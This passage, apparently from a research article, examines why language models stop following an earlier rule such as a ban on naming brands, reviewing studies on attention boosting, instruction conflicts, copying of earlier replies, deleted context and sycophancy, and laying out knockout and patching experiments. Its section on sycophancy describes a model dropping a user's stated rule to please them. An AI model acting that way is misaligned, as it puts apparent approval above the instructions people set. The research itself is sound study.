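On general question answering, InstABoost scored the same as the instruction alone (62.5%), so the gains depend on the task.

Too much attention to an instruction can also take attention away from the question. When the user asked "How do you define art?" and the instruction called for sadness, the model gave a sad answer about art with SpotLight's target set to 20%. At 40%, it only described how sad it felt and ignored the question. With InstABoost, the model stayed on topic even at a high strength. In a similar failure with the brand rule, the model might promise not to name any brands but give no advice about phones.

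Guardieiro and colleagues also offer a theory of why boosting works. It treats the model as applying simple if-then rules, some from the instruction and some from the rest of the text. Suppose that *m* instruction rules and *k* competing rules apply at some step, and the boost adds *B* to the instruction's logits. To override the instruction, the competing rules then have to push harder than before by a factor of roughly

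$$\frac{m\,e^{B}+k}{m+k}$$

With *B* = 2, the factor is 4.2 when there is one rule on each side, but only 1.13 when there are 49 competing rules and one instruction rule. If each new turn adds competing rules, a constant boost should therefore protect an instruction less and less as a conversation grows. Their experiments didn't test this prediction. Xiang's constant boost showed no clear weakness over eight turns, but a short test with one easy rule can't confirm the prediction or rule it out.

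### A boost that changed little

Dangal and Shakya raised attention to existing tokens with little or no benefit. Working from the idea that function words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, help carry information from earlier text, they added up to 2 to the logits of these tokens in all heads. At the highest setting, attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in Llama 3.2 1B, measured at a distance of five tokens.

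GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by an average of 1.6 percentage points at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but got slightly worse at 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, by up to 5 points, although this result comes from only two runs. The paper reports these effects as changes in "degradation", which its methods section defines as the fall in attention with distance, so it isn't entirely clear how much they reflect better or worse predictions.

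The experiment is a useful warning that more attention doesn't automatically improve a model's output. It says less about attention to instructions, for several reasons:

- **The models had no chat training.** They were also small, with at most 3.2 billion parameters, and may never have learned to treat an earlier sentence as a lasting rule.
- **The distances were short.** All were under 100 tokens, whereas the brand rule is 4,000 tokens back. The researchers also confirmed the increase in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so the boost may have done little at the distances where they found no benefit.
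- **The target was different.** Function words are everywhere in a text, and most have nothing to do with any particular instruction. A boost of 2 that raised their attention by 16% to 24% would raise a short instruction's share from 2% to about 13%.

Dangal and Shakya also compared how well models recalled one of several facts. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above all the distractors 84% of the time, compared with 58.5% for Llama 3.2 1B. Attention fell less with distance in OPT-1.3B, so we would expect this difference if recall simply depended on attention, although Dangal and Shakya say the decline in attention would lead us to expect the opposite. Both models did better at 80 tokens than at 10, even though attention was much lower at 80. This is better evidence that recall doesn't simply depend on attention, but it is uncertain because the spacing between the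 facts changed along with the distance.

### Why a successful boost doesn't identify the cause

Boosting attention to an earlier instruction, such as "Do not name any brands", could prevent a lapse even if attention to it had never declined. Similarly, turning up a speaker's microphone makes the speaker easier to understand whether the speaker has become quieter or the room has become louder.

Suppose that the rule's effect is proportional to its share of attention, and that the model names a brand whenever the pull towards naming one is stronger than that effect. Here are two invented ways the model could follow the rule in turn 2 and break it in turn 20.

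| | Turn 2 | Turn 20, attention fell | Turn 20, pull grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule's share of attention | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Effect of the rule | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Pull towards a brand name | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Answer | No brand | Brand | Brand |
| Effect after tripling the share | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Answer after tripling the share | No brand | No brand | No brand |

Tripling the rule's share of attention prevents both lapses, but a loss of attention caused only one of them. In the other, the model's tendency to name a brand might have grown because earlier replies had mentioned brands, or because the latest question was harder to answer without naming one. Restoring the share to its turn-2 level of 3% would distinguish the two cases, because it would prevent only the lapse caused by lost attention.

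The published boosts didn't aim to restore the attention the rules had at the start. SpotLight uses the same 10% target for every head and every conversation. Its gains on single messages show that it does more than restore lost attention, since there was no earlier turn from which attention could have declined. Steering also made the drop over five turns smaller, which is better evidence for the attention explanation than the higher overall level. But repeating the rules reduced the drop too, and repetition changes the text and the hidden states as well as the attention weights.

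Cutting attention to the rule entirely also can't show that dilution caused a lapse. If a model needs only 0.1% of its attention on the rule, it will stop complying when the share is cut to zero but will still comply when dilution lowers the share from 2% to 0.25%. To blame that fall for a lapse, a researcher would have to show that the model complies at 2% and fails at 0.25% when nothing else changes.

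## What else could make a model drop an earlier restriction?

A model could attend to "Do not name any brands" as strongly in turn 20 as in turn 2 and still name a brand when asked about phones. It might treat the question as a change to the rule, copy its own earlier replies, or put what the user seems to want ahead of the rule. It might also have had too little training on long conversations, or the application might have deleted the rule before the model processed the question. More than one of these causes could contribute to a lapse, and some might work partly by changing where the model attends.

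### The newer request looks like an update

People change their minds during a conversation, so a model has to work out which earlier instructions still apply. A user who asks which phone to buy usually wants the name of one, and the model may treat the question as permission to give it, even if an earlier instruction ruled that out. *StateWise* uses test conversations that distinguish user messages that add, amend or revoke a rule from unrelated requests, which leave every rule in force. The phone question should also leave the earlier instruction in force.

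Some models drop an instruction in favour of a newer one even when no other messages come between the two. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose. One rule was in the system prompt and the other was in the user's only message. With just one rule in the input, every model complied at least 94% of the time. When the rules conflicted, compliance with the system prompt, which should take priority, ranged from 10% to 96% across models.

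These conversations were too short for dilution to matter. A preference for recent text could still favour the user's rule, but position can't be the whole explanation, because putting a rule in the system prompt also affected compliance. Compared with putting both rules in the user's message, putting one of them in the system prompt raised compliance with it by 45 percentage points in Gemma 4 31B and lowered it by 29 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Models seem to differ in whose instructions they have learned to prioritise.

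In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe on the hidden state of the last input token, before the reply began, predicted which rule the model would follow with 97% accuracy, weighting both outcomes equally. A classifier that knew only which rules and wordings were involved reached 80%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then added a vector to the hidden states after layer 12 to push the model towards the system prompt. On four of the conflicts, this raised compliance from 13.2% to 53.0% of coherent responses. Using the direction that best separated the two outcomes raised it only to 15.6%, so a signal that predicts the answer doesn't necessarily control it.

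The steering result suggests that the model had enough information to follow the losing rule. Attention may still have played a role, because later layers compute their queries from the altered hidden states and so may have attended to different tokens.

Kariyappa and Suh (2026), in *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, put some distance between the conflicting instructions. They inserted up to eight unrelated exchanges, each a user message and a reply, between the system prompt and the user's conflicting request. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, which allowed the researchers to sort the failures into three kinds:

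- **Missed rule:** the reasoning omits or misstates the system prompt's rule.
- **Wrong decision:** the reasoning mentions the rule but concludes that the other instruction applies.
- **Failed execution:** the reasoning reaches the right conclusion, but the answer breaks the rule anyway.

We would expect lost attention to produce missed rules, and treating the request as an update to produce wrong decisions. When no exchanges came between the rule and the request, most of Qwen3.6 35B's failures on ordinary rules about format and wording were wrong decisions. As more exchanges came between them, failures became more common and a larger share were missed rules. Gemma 4 31B shifted in the same direction, though it failed much less often. So the update explanation may matter more in short conversations and lost attention in longer ones. However, a model might use a rule without writing about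 it, and Kariyappa and Suh caution that written reasoning is not an infallible record of what a model computes.

In another of their tests, the system prompt required Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user later asked for a response in French. Compliance with the system prompt fell from 61.7% after one inserted exchange to 0.0% after eight. But when the researchers asked the model only whether the latest message conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. The rule was still accessible, as it was for the models that could restate a rule they had just broken. But the direct question may have drawn more attention to the rule, so this result fits both explanations.

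The user in these tests asked for something that the system prompt ruled out. The phone question conflicts less directly with the brand rule. If the user set that rule while discussing laptops, it may be unclear whether the rule also covers phones.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, found that models have particular trouble when the user switches tasks. They turned benchmark problems into conversations where the user adds details, revises them or switches to a related task that shares some of the old details. On school mathematics, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% after six such changes, two of each kind. Two added details on their own lowered it to 96.0%, two revisions to 97.0% and two switches to 87.5%.

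The researchers also asked an older model, GPT 5.1, to describe what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after two added details, 96% after two revisions and 82% after two switches. Many failures after a switch may therefore start with the model misunderstanding the request. Attention could contribute to that misunderstanding, but the large difference in accuracy between kinds of change suggests that the number of turns isn't the main factor. The conflicts that Chen and colleagues tested also lowered accuracy, even within a single message.

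Rewording the original rule could help separate the update explanation from lost attention. The user might say, "Do not name any brands in this conversation, even if I later ask what to buy." An equally long version without the clarification would be just as far from the phone question. If the clarification prevents most lapses, uncertainty about the rule's scope was probably an important cause.

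Canaverde and colleagues instead clarified later in the conversation whether the old rules still applied. When their simulated user introduced a new rule, the message either cancelled the old ones or included a phrase such as "Do not forget the existing rules". That removes the ambiguity, but the phrase also reminds the model of the old rules.

### The model copies its own earlier replies

After twenty turns, much of the model's input is its own earlier replies. Suppose the user asked about headphones in turn 12 and the model named a brand despite being told not to. When the user later asks the phone question, the input contains both the instruction and a reply that breaks it, and the model may imitate the reply. This could explain why lapses continue once they begin, but it explains the first lapse only if earlier replies already had the unwanted feature, perhaps because the user introduced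 the rule partway through the conversation.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of such copying from real conversations. In one, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for simplifying complex data, and three turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead", a different method. The model carried over a setting from the UMAP code and introduced a bug, but it wrote correct code when its earlier reply was left out of the input. In another, the user asked for a new function, but the model largely reproduced a different one from its first reply.

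The researchers also tested four models on 103 mathematics problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece, the format in which Laban and colleagues had found large losses. Accuracy partially recovered when the software replaced each of the model's past replies with a short placeholder. This is probably because models often attempt a solution before they have all the information, and that attempt stays in the conversation. The recovery was only partial, so copying can't account for the whole loss.

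Removing old replies also reduces dilution, so the mathematics result is also consistent with lost attention. Replacing the replies with filler text of the same length is a better control, because it keeps the number of tokens but removes the material a model could copy. Huang and colleagues had flagged problems in 14.3% of turns, and none remained when they used such filler. This improvement may be partly automatic, since filler gives a model little to carry over, but length alone evidently didn't cause those problems.

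When each past reply in 350 real conversations was replaced with a one-sentence summary, a judge model rated the resulting answers about as good as those based on the full conversation, or better, for three of the four models. The answers were also typically about 25% shorter. Removing the replies entirely lowered quality somewhat, mostly when the user was following up on something the model had written. Earlier replies can help a model stay consistent as well as mislead it.

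None of these tests involved a standing restriction. For the brand rule, a researcher could replace just the brand name in the headphone reply with "a mid-priced pair", keeping the conversation's length and the rule's position almost the same. If the phone answer then contains no brand, the earlier slip was probably responsible. Copying also tends to leave recognisable traces, such as the UMAP setting in the t-SNE code.

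### Training included too few long conversations

A model may have learned to follow instructions mainly from short exchanges, where the instruction was nearly always close to the answer. Such a model may never have learned that a rule remains in force through twenty turns on other subjects. This explanation overlaps with lost attention, because training determines the queries and keys that produce the attention weights. But training on short exchanges could also affect what the model does with a rule after attending to it.

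*DIAL* (2026) provides some evidence that training matters, using an unusual system. DIAL is an adapter, a small network attached to a language model. It receives an instruction separately from the conversation and edits the model's hidden states at every token to strengthen that instruction. In the multi-turn test, each conversation had ten requests, and the model had to work a given concept, such as superhero stories, into every answer. Judge models scored each answer from 0 to 2.

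For comparison, the researchers put the instruction in the first user message, with no adapter. They also tested LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights, with a line containing the concept at the start of the first reply. For the versions with long-context training, they added one to four unrelated earlier exchanges to half of the training examples.

| How the model received the instruction | Long-context training | Overall score at turn 10 |
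|---|---|---|
| In the first user message | No | 0.25 |
| Through the adapter, at every token | No | 0.75 |
| Through the adapter, at every token | Yes | 1.33–1.49 (range over all ten turns) |
| In a line at the start of the first reply (LoRA) | No | 0.16 |
| In a line at the start of the first reply (LoRA) | Yes | 0.12 |

When the adapter was trained only on single exchanges, its effect weakened over the conversation. The score for expressing the concept fell from 1.55 in the first answer to 0.69 in the tenth. The instruction was available to the adapter at every token and never got further away, so distance from it can't explain the decline. Adding long-context examples to the training largely solved the problem.

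However, the same kind of training didn't help the LoRA version, which is more like an ordinary model that has to remember a rule from the first turn. The added exchanges came before the instruction and were unrelated to it, so this version apparently practised handling long inputs but not following an old instruction, a skill the adapter didn't need to learn. The results show that training on longer conversations can make steering last, but not that it would teach a chat model to keep a rule like the one about brands.

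*DIAL* attributes the decline in the version without an adapter to decaying attention, but its multi-turn test measures only the answers. The score for expressing the concept fell from 1.44 in the first answer to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 by the tenth. A simpler explanation for the steep early drop might be that the model treated the instruction as applying only to the first request, since both were in the same message.

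A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on equal amounts of text, one on short conversations and the other on long ones in which a rule from the first turn still applies to the last answer. If the second copy followed old rules better than the first but gave them no more attention, the improvement would have to come from how it used the information. If it also gave them more attention, poor training might cause lapses by reducing attention to old rules.

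### The rule is no longer in the input

A model may drop a rule such as "Do not name any brands" because the application has stopped sending it to the model, even though the chat window still displays it. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex clear or compress old material when the context window fills up, according to Huang and colleagues. Chat applications may do the same, for instance by using Anthropic's summarising feature. A summary might omit the brand rule or soften it to "the user is not interested in particular brands", and a model could reasonably set that aside when the user asks what to buy.

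Developers could easily overlook this problem if they measure only average quality. In one version of an experiment on real conversations, Huang and colleagues kept only the latest exchange and the new message. Three of the four models still gave answers of comparable quality, partly because 36.4% of later user messages made sense on their own. But an application that worked this way would lose every rule from the first turn by the third turn. Huang and colleagues' one-sentence summaries were safer for restrictions because they replaced the model's replies but left the user's messages intact.

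Missing text is the easiest of these causes to check for if you can see the exact input, because you can search it for the rule. A heatmap built from the real input would have no column for a deleted rule. Someone who sees only the chat window could ask the model to quote its earlier instructions. A word-for-word quotation is good evidence that the rule is still there, while a vague paraphrase might mean that a summary has replaced it. The pattern of lapses is also evidence, because deletion should cause a sudden drop in compliance at a particular length, much like the one Dongre and colleagues produced with a sliding window, while dilution should usually cause a gradual decline.

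### The model favours what the user seems to want

Training that rewards answers people like can make a model too agreeable, a tendency known as sycophancy. The model might process the brand rule correctly, and even treat it as still in force, but name a phone because that seems more likely to please. The evidence that sycophancy causes models to drop earlier restrictions is thin. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that it might draw a model away from a persona with socially undesirable traits, but they didn't test this. Kruthof's finding that demanding users lower adherence more than neutral ones do is also relevant, although the demanding users asked for additional content and never expressed displeasure at the constraints.

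In the phone conversation, the same user set the rule and presumably wants the model to keep it, so sycophancy predicts a lapse only if the model gives more weight to the wish implied by the latest message than to the one stated earlier. The prediction is clearer when a company's system prompt bans brand names and a user wants the model to name a brand.

A researcher could test for this effect by varying the user's mood just before the phone question. In one version, the user complains that the advice so far has been too vague. In the other, the user makes a neutral remark of the same length. More lapses after the complaint would suggest sycophancy, especially if the rule receives the same share of attention in both versions.

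### What reminders show

Reminders usually improve compliance, and people sometimes take this as evidence that the model had stopped attending to the instruction. Leins and colleagues ran a test with 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. Every four turns, four judge models rated the student's latest messages on an 18-item clinical scale from 0 to 54, where higher scores mean more pronounced symptoms.

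Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers compared three kinds of reminder. One repeated the full description of the persona, and another only told the model to remember the persona from its system prompt. For the third, a separate model compared the latest ratings with the first ones and wrote a few sentences about what to change. Some reminders came at fixed times, and others only when the score had moved about 4.3 points from its starting value.

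| Reminder | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 7.6 |
| Pointer to the system prompt | Fixed | 22% | 10.9 |
| Pointer to the system prompt | After drift | 27% | 10.6 |
| Full persona | Fixed | 35% | 13.2 |
| Full persona | After drift | 38% | 12.9 |
| Tailored instruction | After drift | 87% | 18.9 |

The percentages cover only the period from turn 8 onwards, when reminders could start to have an effect. About 8 of the 20 points lost without reminders were lost before then. Dilution would also be strongest early on, when each new message adds a large fraction to the text. But the student may have described the worst mishaps first and had fewer left to report later.

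Sending reminders only after signs of drift had no clear overall advantage over sending them on a fixed schedule. The content of the reminder mattered more, although the success of the tailored instructions is hard to interpret. The model that wrote them saw ratings on the same 18 items that determined the final score, so it could steer the student towards what the test measured. It could also draw on the recent conversation, which the other reminders didn't use.

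Each reminder was visible to the model for only one reply, and its effect was brief. When reminders repeated the full persona on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.82 points over intervals that included a reminder and fell by an average of 5.19 over those that didn't, though the second figure includes the steep initial decline. The replies written under a reminder stayed in the conversation, so the model could have copied their style, but having them there wasn't enough to keep it in character.

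Other experiments also found large benefits from repetition. In *DIAL*'s multi-turn test without an adapter, restating the instruction in every user message raised the overall score at turn 10 from 0.25 to 1.34. Tack and colleagues had GPT 5.5 write database queries in conversations where the user switched tasks. Restating everything the user currently wanted raised accuracy from 65% to 75%. Accuracy was 80% when the whole task was in one message.

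These benefits don't show what caused the original failures, because repeating a rule changes several things at once. If the user writes "Remember, do not name any brands" just before the phone question, the rule is now more recent and appears twice, and either change can raise its share of attention. The user has also made clear that the rule still applies, so the model has less reason to treat the question as an update. The reminder also restores the rule if the application had deleted it, competes with any bad examples in earlier replies, and makes the user's wishes clear to an overly agreeable model. Most of these ambiguities also apply to the system prompt repetition that Li and colleagues tested.

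Leins and colleagues' pointer is somewhat more informative because it didn't repeat the persona. It helped, so the original description must still have been in the input in a usable form, and the improvement can't have come from restoring missing text or adding another copy. But the pointer may have worked by making clear that the persona still applied, or by producing queries that drew more attention to the system prompt, and the ratings don't show which.

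Checking for violations can also work. Kariyappa and Suh tried warning the model when a new message conflicts with an earlier instruction, and separately tried having it review and correct a draft. The better method reduced violations of ordinary rules by 81% to 99% in three models. During a review, the model sees the rule and the offending answer side by side and has to answer a direct question about them, so a review could correct a lapse caused by lost attention as easily as one caused by a wrong decision.

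## How should a claim read off a heatmap be tested?

According to the heatmap explanation of the phone answer, the model named a brand because it attended to the last turn and not to "Do not name any brands". A researcher could test this by raising the restriction's attention share to its level in comparable conversations where the model complied, and changing nothing else. If the explanation is right, the model would stop naming brands.

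Testing this requires an open model, preferably one with ordinary attention in every layer, because blocking attention to the rule in a hybrid model would leave the linear layers' memory untouched. But it makes sense to begin with experiments that only change the text, since they take little effort and may reveal another cause before anyone has to intervene inside the model.

### Vary the text first

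The researcher writes out the conversation in advance, including the model's earlier replies, so that two versions differ only where intended. The restriction comes after a short fixed exchange so that it doesn't include the first token, which is likely to be an attention sink.

The researcher should first compare conversations that include the rule against naming brands with conversations where a neutral sentence of the same length replaces it. If the model avoids brands in 91% of conversations with the rule and 20% without it, the rule's effect is 71 percentage points. The researcher should also replace "Which phone should I buy?" with a question that doesn't invite a brand name, such as "What makes a phone battery last?" The model might then avoid brands 98% of the time with or without the rule, so high compliance wouldn't show whether the rule had any influence.

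*Dead text or binding clause?* measures a rule's effect this way, replacing the rule with a placeholder of equal length. It also measures the effect of deleting the rule, and the two methods agreed no more often than chance about which rules mattered. That comparison covered only ten rules, but a placeholder is the safer choice because it keeps everything else in the same position.

The next step is to separate the length of the conversation from the distance between the rule and the question. If the rule always comes first, the two grow together. *ComplexIF* (2026), a benchmark of conversations with many constraints, found no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns, but it notes that it couldn't fully separate length from the age of a rule for this reason. Three conditions are enough to do so:

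| Condition | Length of conversation | Distance from rule to question |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 500 tokens | 450 tokens |
| Long, rule late | 4,000 tokens | 450 tokens |
| Long, rule early | 4,000 tokens | 3,900 tokens |

If attention share determines compliance, dilution should lower compliance from the first condition to the second, and a preference for nearby text should lower it from the second to the third.

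The filler's content matters as much as its length. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) tested whether small open models could retrieve a fact such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" from texts of up to 32,000 tokens. With random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time at every length from 8,000 tokens up. With statements about other secret codes as filler, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The average number of these contradictions rose from 0.8 at 512 tokens to 50.5 at 32,768, so a researcher who used only this kind of filler would have attributed an effect of content to length.

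For the brand rule, neutral filler could be about gardening, and competing filler could include an earlier reply that recommends a particular laptop. Blank space is a poor substitute for neutral text. Liu found that 4,096 tokens of whitespace lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0%, while neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

Content also affects compliance with standing rules. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) reports that Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while its compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. Gamage also tested two models with padding of the same token count and found that the content of the added text accounted for 62% to 100% of the effect.

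The brand rule is a prohibition, so a test that used only "answer in French" might miss the problem. *ContextEcho* (2026) offers another reason to try several rules. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies late in a real coding session with its replies at the same position after filler. Replies were 13.8 times as long after the real session when the rule was to answer without a preamble, but there was no difference when the rule fixed the exact output, such as a one-word answer.

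A researcher also needs to know that the model would have followed the rule at the start. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) gave two commercial models a coding rule, then an unrelated request, then a request for the full code. It counted only trials in which the model had followed the rule at first. But the first answer, which follows the rule, stays in the conversation, where the model can copy it. Asking the first question in a separate copy of the conversation avoids this.

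### Measure both the answer and the logits

The main outcome is the compliance rate, which a program can calculate by searching the answers for brand and product names. The second outcome is how strongly the model leans towards a brand. To measure this, the researcher starts every answer with the same words, such as "I would buy the", and compares the logits for the next token:

$$G=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{w\in B}\ell_w-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{w\in N}\ell_w$$

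Here $\ell_w$ is the logit of word *w*, *B* is a set of brand words such as "Samsung", and *N* is a set of generic words such as "cheapest". A positive gap *G* favours a brand. The fixed opening probably makes a brand more likely in every condition, so only differences in the gap between conditions are meaningful.

The compliance rate can hide large changes in the gap. If the model had only two words to choose from, lowering the gap from 6 to 3 would reduce the probability of the brand from 99.8% to 95.3%, and the answers would look almost the same. Lowering the gap by the same amount, from 1 to −2, would reduce the probability from 73% to 12%. Huang (2026) ran into this problem in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* with GPT-2 small, which got 0% of arithmetic questions and 99.5% of copying tasks right. Its arithmetic accuracy couldn't fall any further, even if the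 log-probability of the right answer did.

The gap can't replace the compliance rate either, because a shift at one position doesn't show that the model would write different text (Eftekharizadeh, 2026, *What Would Falsify It?*). The choice of measure can also change which parts of the text seem important. In patching experiments on GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the last word of a subject seemed more important when effects were measured by probability than by logit difference. Researchers should therefore choose their measures before they see any results.

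### Block the restriction

Text experiments can show that distance or competing text causes lapses, but they can't show that the effect works through attention. Liu measured attention and accuracy in the same trials, which few studies of long texts do. Attention to the relevant fact explained 35% to 58% of the variance in how much probability the correct answer lost, while text length explained at most 8%. But a second code for the river takes attention from the first and also supplies a wrong answer, so the correlation can't show which of these lowered the correct answer's probability. Liu didn't change attention directly and describes the evidence as predictive, not causal.

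The simplest way to change attention is attention knockout. The researcher sets the logit for chosen pairs of tokens to minus infinity, as in *Back to the Question* (2026). This makes the attention weights for those pairs zero and increases the head's other weights.

The test needs two knockouts:

1. Block the answer tokens from attending to the restriction. This removes the direct path but leaves relay.
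2. Block every token after the restriction from attending to it. This removes both the direct path and relay. The software has to reprocess the conversation, because the stored keys and values of the later tokens already contain traces of the rule.

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, made the same comparison in models that had to name the fruit in a picture and then solve an unrelated mathematics puzzle. LLaVA-OneVision 7B named the fruit correctly 64.9% of the time without blocking. Accuracy fell to 33.4% when only the token being generated was blocked from attending to the picture, and to 15.0% when every token after the picture was blocked, so other tokens apparently relayed some of the information. But in the 0.5B version, accuracy was higher when every later token was blocked (31.1%) than when only the token being generated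 was (6.4%), because the model more often denied there was a fruit or named something from the puzzle in the second case. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how much relay contributes.

The effect of a knockout also depends on its timing. When Gupta and colleagues blocked the instruction just as LLaVA-OneVision 7B moved from the fruit to the puzzle, it answered the puzzle in 0.2% of cases, compared with 83.9% normally. A model might likewise use the brand rule only when it is about to name a product. The researcher should first block the rule for the whole answer, then block it for shorter stretches to find out when the model uses it.

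Here are some invented values of the gap *G*:

| Conversation | No knockout | Direct path blocked | All paths blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Model fails, rule has lost its influence | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Model fails, rule is outweighed | +1 | +3 | +6 |

In the first row, the rule lowers the gap by 5, and blocking only the direct path removes 2 of those 5. The failing conversations are more informative. If the model had stopped using the rule, blocking it should change nothing. If blocking it raises the gap from +1 to +6, the rule was still lowering the gap by 5, as it did in the compliant conversation, but some other influence in favor of brands outweighed it.

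Every knockout needs a control, because any knockout forces heads to redistribute their weights. One control is to block a neutral passage of the same length near the rule, and another is to block a passage that gets a similar share of attention. If blocking these passages has the same effect as blocking the rule, the effect isn't specific to the rule. Researchers who block only some layers should also try different numbers of layers. *Instruction Anchor* (2026) did this with instructions to models that process images, and its conclusions about attention stayed the same.

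Comparing two conversations can also reveal programming errors. The conversations should be identical except that one has the restriction where the other has a neutral sentence of the same length. If no later token can attend to that passage, its wording can't affect the model's later outputs, so the gaps should be equal apart from rounding. If they aren't, the code has failed to block some path from the passage to later tokens.

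### Patch a compliant run into a failing one

Knockouts show what happens when information is missing, while activation patching can show which internal states would have prevented a lapse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends choosing two inputs that differ in just one respect, since patching can only trace the difference between them.

For the brand rule, the two inputs could contain the same sentences in a different order. In the first conversation, turn 1 is a neutral sentence and a turn near the end is "Do not name any brands". The second conversation swaps the two. If both sentences have the same number of tokens, every other token stays in the same position. The researcher then looks for pairs of conversations in which the model follows the rule when it is recent and breaks it when it is old.

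While the model processes the failing conversation, the researcher replaces a state with the corresponding one from the compliant conversation. The recovery is

$$R=\frac{G_{\text{patched}}-G_{\text{failing}}}{G_{\text{compliant}}-G_{\text{failing}}}$$

If the gap is +1 in the failing run, −3 in the compliant run and −2 after patching, the recovery is (−3)/(−4), or 75%. A recovery of 0% means the patch left the gap unchanged, and 100% means it brought the gap to its value in the compliant run.

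The ratio becomes unstable when the two runs barely differ. With gaps of +0.1 and −0.1, a patch that lowers the gap to −0.5 has a recovery of 300%. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) uses the same formula and drops pairs with small denominators, which removed 27 of 256 pairs in one of its tasks. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) note in *Matryoshka Attribution* that when normalised logit differences are averaged, values far above 1 can cancel out low ones. Reporting the unnormalised gaps as well makes both problems visible.

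The researcher can start by patching the hidden state at the last position, one layer at a time. A sharp rise in recovery between two layers shows roughly where the difference reaches the answer. The researcher can then patch the attention outputs of groups of heads.

Patching should go in both directions, because each can miss heads that the other finds. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two kinds of circuit. In one, either of two heads can deliver the rule alone. Copying either head's output from the compliant run into the failing run restores compliance, but damaging only one head in the compliant run has no effect. In the other, the model needs both heads, so damaging either one causes a lapse, but restoring only one has no effect.

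A high recovery doesn't show that the patch carried the rule. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) moved a head's activation in Qwen2.5-7B from a question about adding times into one about subtracting them. This raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21. But an activation from another prompt that required subtraction raised it by 1.34, so the first activation had carried general information about the context rather than an instruction to add.

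The brand test needs a similar control. The researcher could patch from a conversation without the rule in which the model happened to give generic advice. If this lowers the gap as much as the main patch does, the main patch has transferred a tendency to speak generically, which may have little to do with the rule.

### Restore attention in graded doses

Patching a head's output changes both how much attention the rule got and what the head took from it. To test the heatmap claim, the researcher has to change only the weights. If the restriction's share is *s* in the failing run and should be *s*\*, the head needs this addition to the logits of the restriction's tokens:

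$$b=\log\frac{s^*(1-s)}{s\,(1-s^*)}$$

Raising an attention share from 1% to 3% requires adding 1.12 to the corresponding scores before the softmax. The right amount differs between heads, and changes in early layers alter the shares in later ones, so the software has to calculate each head's amount layer by layer as the model runs.

A dose of 0 sets the share of attention on the rule to its level in the failing run, and a dose of 1 sets it to its level in the compliant run. The researcher measures compliance at doses of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and separately at higher doses. If lost attention caused the lapses, a dose of 1 should bring compliance close to the level in conversations where the rule is recent, and lowering the share in compliant runs to the failing level should cause lapses. If compliance improves only at a dose of 5, extra attention can prevent the lapse, but the lost attention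 probably didn't cause it.

Testing several doses is better than testing two because the response may not be linear. In Liu's retrieval task, Qwen2.5-1.5B lost almost nothing until the share of attention on the relevant fact fell to about 35%, and then failed abruptly. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) found a smoother relationship in four models that judged statements true or false. When they gradually weakened or reversed the signal from an important neuron, the effects of later components changed almost linearly within the natural range but levelled off beyond it.

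According to the heatmap claim, heavy attention to the latest turn also causes lapses. The researcher can test this by taking the restored attention entirely from the latest turn in one version and from the rest of the conversation in another, leaving the latest turn's share unchanged. If both versions prevent lapses equally well, heavy attention to the latest turn did not itself cause them.

A boost may fail because it came at the wrong time. Gupta and colleagues multiplied attention to a picture by about 11 in LLaVA-OneVision 7B, which was asked to describe a contradiction between the picture and a caption. Boosting the picture throughout the answer lowered the share of fully correct answers from 21.3% to 8.6%. Boosting the picture or the caption only when the model needed it raised the share to 49.8%. The brand test should therefore compare a boost over the whole answer with one just before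 a product name. If neither works, the loss may have occurred in relay, so the researcher should also restore attention from the phone question's tokens.

For each size of attention boost tested, the researcher should give a control passage the same boost, as in Xiang's experiment. The researcher should also check whether the answers remain useful. Guardieiro and colleagues did this by scoring fluency and relevance as well as compliance for multipliers from 3 to 19.

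### What each explanation predicts

Two more changes to the text help test the rival explanations. Clarifying that the rule covers later requests tests whether the model treated a later request as an update to the rule, and replacing brand names in earlier replies tests whether the model was copying them.

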